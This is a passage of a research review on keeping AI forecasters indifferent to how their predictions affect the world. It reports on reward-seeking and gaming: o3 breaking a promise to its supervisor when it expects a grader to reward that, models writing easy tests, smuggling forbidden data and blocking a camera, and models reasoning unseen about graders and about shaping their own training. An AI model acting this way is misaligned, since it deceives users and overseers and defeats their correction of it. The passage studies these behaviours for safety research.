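Critics of the 2025 version also warned that selecting for accuracy could produce a deceptive agent even if the developers didn't intend it. The 2026 paper responds with the bound and a requirement that the system explain its forecasts in statements people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might have internal representations it can't express in such statements. A hidden optimizer could then give coherent explanations while distorting the answers about harm, and the main protection would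 be the argument that such predictors are rare.

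## What fine-tuning and deployment feedback do to blindness

Most current forecasting systems are large language models, which developers train in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text, supervised fine-tuning trains it on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it based on its own outputs. Training can be blind to the effects of the model's answers in one stage but not in the next.

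### Predicting a text that already exists

In pretraining, the network processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The training code scores this forecast against the actual next token, then feeds the network that token whatever the forecast was. If an old article contains the words "depositors queued" and the network predicted "slept" after "depositors", it gets a bad score and its next input is still "queued". No forecast can make the rest of the article easier to predict, so a bribe like Emily's can't work through the network's outputs.

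The network's internal calculations are less short-sighted. A language model can reuse work it did at earlier positions in the text, so the learning signal that reaches the work at one position is

effect on the loss here + sum over later positions of the effect on the loss there.

Training can therefore teach a network to compute things that only help later, even if the current prediction gets slightly worse. Wu, Morris and Levine named this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), and tested for it by deleting the second part of the signal. They found clear pre-caching in an artificial task. In ordinary text, the models mostly seemed to compute things that helped with the current token and happened to help later too, although pre-caching increased with model size. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that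 Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before it began a line of verse, then wrote the line to lead to it.

Pre-caching doesn't break blindness, because the early work affects the later score only within the network, not through the text or the world. But when people use the model, its outputs become part of the text it reads next, and it can then use the same ability to shape what follows.

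Blind pretraining can also teach steering by example. Suppose the officials in the training text routinely call shaky banks sound to keep depositors calm. A model that continues an official's statement about a shaky bank will call it sound too, because an official would. A reader who mistakes this for a forecast may leave her money in the bank, even though training never rewarded the model for calming anyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argues more broadly that models pick up human drives such as self-preservation from imitating human text.

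Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on a smaller set of examples. If people wrote the examples in advance, it is as blind as pretraining. But developers often have a model write many answers and then train on the ones that scored well. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists this step, called rejection sampling, in the recipe for DeepSeek R1. The training code is the same as for human examples, but the choice of examples depends on how the model's own answers scored.

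### When the model's output produces its own score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and the training code turns a reaction to it into a reward. The reaction may come from a person who rates the answer, an automatic grader such as a set of software tests, or events in the world. The update then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

A stop-gradient doesn't keep this process blind, because the update compares answers that had different effects and favours those whose effects brought a higher reward. This happens even though the training code already treats each reward as a fixed number and no gradient passes through the rater or the world.

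In the crowdfunding example, it matters a lot which forecasts the developers compare. Suppose the website's model sometimes forecasts 60% for a campaign, which is the honest answer, and sometimes 80%. The developers might publish one forecast per campaign and compare scores across campaigns. Or they might draw both forecasts for the same campaign, publish one at random, and score both against the outcome.

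| Comparison | Expected penalty for 60% | Expected penalty for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Across campaigns, each with its own published forecast | 0.240 | 0.232 |
| Within one campaign, with a shared outcome | 0.232 | 0.256 |

If training compares forecasts across campaigns, the model learns to forecast 80%, because each forecast gets credit for the donors it attracted. If training compares two forecasts within one campaign, any gain in predictability benefits both equally and cancels, as in Hudson's zero-sum competition. To first order, only the matching term remains, and small updates move the model towards 60%.

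The popular method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does compare several answers to the same question, but its standard form has a different defect for forecasters. It divides each score by the spread of scores within the group, so with two forecasts the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. If the chance of rain is 60%, a forecast of 80% beats a forecast of 60% whenever it rains, so it wins 60% of the time. Dividing by the spread thus makes a proper scoring rule improper, and the model learns to exaggerate even about the weather, which its forecasts don't affect.

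Training with human raters removes a different kind of blindness, because the reward can depend on how a forecast affects the rater. If a rater grades a bank-run forecast before anyone publishes it, the bank's fate can't affect the reward, but the rater's feelings can, and a nervous rater may prefer to read 5%. Bengio and colleagues object to training on human feedback because it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, attributes AI assistants' tendency to flatter their users to this kind of training.

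Reinforcement learning was once a small adjustment at the end of training, but according to Lambert, it now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. His example is Beam, a recent model whose developers pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

### Forecasters trained on resolved and live questions

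A forecaster can learn by reinforcement and still be blind to its effect on events, as long as the events it predicts are already over. Suppose developers ask the model in December whether a bank failed in June, and give it only information from before June. The model reasons, gives a probability and receives a score immediately.

Published work on training forecasters this way relies mainly on such resolved questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 machine-generated questions and 10,000 from a prediction market. They removed GRPO's division by the spread of scores, and also tried a method that compares each answer with a baseline. When they combined seven forecasts per question, the model had a Brier penalty of 0.193 on later questions, about level with OpenAI's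 much larger o1, and its probabilities were better calibrated than o1's.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also from 2025, Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated questions from news reports. Their 8-billion-parameter model could search only a stored collection of news, so later articles couldn't give away the answers. In their tests on events from May to August 2025, it matched much larger commercial models.

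Until recently, the best entries in forecasting tournaments used general-purpose models with added tools for gathering information, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic, a forecasting company, set out to train models for the task instead. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a later agent that, on 200 held-out questions, was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at one-fifteenth the cost per forecast. Mantic built "point-in-time" tools for the agent, which let a model search for information as of a chosen date.

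The company then used the agent to make 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. For each of 50 scenarios, the agent forecast what would follow if it happened and if it didn't. Investors could act on forecasts like these, so a later version trained on the outcomes would now be learning from events that earlier versions could have affected.

Training on live questions is blind only if nobody acts on the answers before the developers score them, as with a counterfactual oracle. Rewards from live questions also arrive slowly. Both are reasons to prefer resolved questions, but those run out and become outdated, and a company with thousands of users has a steady supply of new ones.

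Rewarding a model based on market prices is riskier than rewarding it based on the outcomes of events. If traders adopted a published forecast, the price would move to match it, and a model scored against the next day's price would get a perfect score whatever it forecast. A model rewarded for trading profits could buy shares at 50 cents, publish a forecast of 70% and sell to its readers at the higher price, regardless of the event's outcome. Turtel and colleagues calculated that their model's bets would have earned $127 in hypothetical profit, compared with $92 for o1. They used past prices, which the bets couldn't move, but training on profits from real trades would reward a model for moving prices.

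A model trained on resolved questions can still exploit how the questions were chosen. A program that writes questions from news reports may tend to ask about things that happened, since newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. A model could then improve its score by inferring this bias and raising its forecasts. This wouldn't influence any event, but it would teach the model to study whatever produces its score.

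### Models that follow the grader

A plain predictor and a score-seeking predictor give the same answers on old records, so no one can tell them apart by their scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate similar cases in language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

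To measure whether a model follows its grader or its users, the researchers train two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of computer code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents describe the grader as rewarding, the model is following the grader rather than the users. As a check, the researchers trained other models to satisfy the preferences of a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority.

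Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more often than earlier ones did. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

One evaluation made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task:

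| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would earn a reward. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

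Developers can't rely on a model to mention such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

None of these models was a forecaster, and the results come from coding tasks, where a grader may reward something its developers don't want. A proper scoring rule applied to resolved questions rewards accurate probabilities, which are what a forecaster's developers want. A forecaster that pursued reward from such a grader would therefore be a score-seeking predictor, harmless on old records but not necessarily on live questions. The o3 results make it more plausible that reinforcement learning produces such a predictor, but nobody has demonstrated one that steers events.

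In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't disprove the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

### Why such a habit might spread

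A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps explain when a habit grows. It borrows from population genetics. If a habit appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score better than average by Ā, then each batch of training raises the logarithm of the habit's weight by

κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A companion equation for the reward itself, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

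The formula favours habits that work across many kinds of task. Suppose training covers 100 equally common kinds, and the model uses a trick that works in only one of them. If it uses the trick in half of its attempts at that kind, the trick appears in 0.5% of all attempts. A habit of asking what the grader rewards might appear in 2% of attempts at every kind of task. If both improve the score equally when used, the general habit initially gains weight four times as fast.

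*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, breaks changes in a model's traits into separate, measurable training pressures. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks.

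This gives some reason to hope that narrow training is safer. If a forecaster is trained only on resolved questions under one scoring rule, its tasks vary little, so a general habit of studying graders has less advantage over simply learning to forecast. But developers usually start from a general-purpose model that may already have the habit. In the formula, a habit with π = 0 can't grow, so the starting model matters as much as the rewards developers add.

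### Answers that shape the next version

Even when a forecast can't affect an event, it can affect the training update, and therefore the model's later behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai occasionally reasons about how training on its actions could change its later behaviour, for example that a bad action could become more likely if training reinforced it. The researchers weren't trying to provoke such reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of earlier reasoning about graders.

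In these examples the model seems to be protecting goals it thinks its developers want. The same reasoning could protect goals the developers don't want. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. Its examples include the model considering how training might favour one forecast over another, and asking the developers to exclude an output from training.

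This means a predictor could shape its successors even when it is trained on resolved questions. Suppose a model had the goal of making its successors give alarming forecasts about banks. It could give alarming answers on questions where they happened to be right, and training might then reinforce alarm in general. It couldn't get far with wrong answers, because they would score badly. Training on old events still limits what such a model can do, but it no longer guarantees that the model is indifferent to the effects of its answers.

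Developers may also have trouble telling what a model believes about its situation. In a post on what it calls metagaming, OpenAI describes a reinforcement learning run in which the model's reasoning became so elaborate by the end that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

### Freezing the predictor

The simplest way to keep a predictor blind is to stop training it before the consequences of its predictions can affect that training. Developers would freeze its parameters after a blind training stage and put any planning, searching or acting into separate code that people can inspect, as Bengio and colleagues propose. That code can fetch recent news and include it in a question, so the frozen predictor can still use new information.

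It is hard to find a blind version to freeze. Lambert says it is unclear whether a base model with almost no learned reasoning still exists, even inside the laboratories. Developers now add worked reasoning to the later part of pretraining, and much of it probably comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A network that imitates such text can pick up habits that rewards produced in another model, even if it never receives a reward itself.

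A frozen predictor can also become the weak point of a larger system. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio describes building an agent by asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. He warns that if developers separately train a policy to choose the actions, it may find the questions that the predictor gets wrong. For example, a predictor that recognises 99% of harmful plans would still pass about ten out of 1,000, and a policy that gained from harmful plans would learn to propose those ten. Bengio suggests having the predictor estimate its confidence in each answer, so that the system can reject a plan when confidence is low. This helps only if the predictor's confidence is low where its answers are unreliable.

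### Starting from different data

LawZero wants to replace the usual pretraining objective. Its data keep people's claims apart from established facts, so the predictor would have to work out whether the reassuring official's bank was in fact sound. Unlike freezing, this addresses the steering that a language model can copy from people.

Bengio says that developers could reuse the raw text and most of the methods behind today's models, but the case rests mainly on theory. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the program that would sort the text but don't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero acknowledges that its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Nobody can say how accurate such a predictor would be compared with the forecasters that Mantic and others have built from language models until someone trains one at scale.

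### Approval in place of outcomes

When a task needs a model that takes many steps, developers can limit which consequences earn a reward. In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it looks. The overseer may consider the future, but what actually happens later doesn't affect that step's score.

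They tested it on three tasks where a model could cheat over several steps:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write easy tests that its later code would pass.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, under a reward with a hidden bias. Ordinary training taught it to smuggle forbidden information about applicants into its summaries.
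- An agent in a simple grid world earned rewards for pushing boxes while a camera watched. It learned to block the camera so that it could collect more reward than its designers intended.

MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in all three. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it can reduce performance when an overseer doesn't see why an early step is worth taking.

For a forecaster, the overseer would approve or reject each bank-run forecast before publication, and the developers would never use what the bank did next to set the reward. This removes the reward for causing a run. But an overseer who thinks ahead may approve a forecast of 10% because she expects it to calm depositors, and the model would then learn to give calming forecasts. Training with MONA is therefore blind to a forecast's actual effects but not to the effects the overseer expects, while Bengio and colleagues'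 ban covers both. An overseer who judged only the quality of the evidence and reasoning would come closer to the ban, though the model would then learn her mistakes along with her knowledge.

### Whether lost blindness can return

If developers have trained a forecaster on live outcomes, switching to resolved questions may reduce any manipulation it learned. Retraining had this effect on a predictor in Hudson's toy experiment. The Beam report also found that changes to the reward predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour.

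The Beam formula shows when to expect training to reduce a steering habit. A website model that always reports 80% where the truth is 60% loses accuracy on old campaigns, so the habit has a negative Ā and training shrinks it. A score-seeking predictor that reports 60% on old campaigns and 80% on live ones loses no accuracy on the old ones, so the habit's Ā is zero and the formula predicts no change. Removing the reward for steering therefore stops this habit from growing but does not remove it.

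Højmark and colleagues expect the same problem with reward-seeking in general. More varied training examples normally correct a model that has learned the wrong aim, but a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score well on those too, so training might only teach it more about graders. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, narrows the gap between what developers reward and what they ask for, for instance by explicitly permitting behaviour that the reward would encourage anyway. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

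Developers could at least measure whether a repair had worked. They could teach one copy of the forecaster that its grader scores published forecasts against what then happens, teach another that the grader scores only forecasts nobody has read, and ask both about the same crowdfunding campaign. Both copies of a plain predictor would give the same forecast, while a score-seeking predictor would skew its forecast only where it expected that to raise its score. If the copies still disagreed after retraining, it would be safer to discard that version and return to a checkpoint from before the live rewards began.
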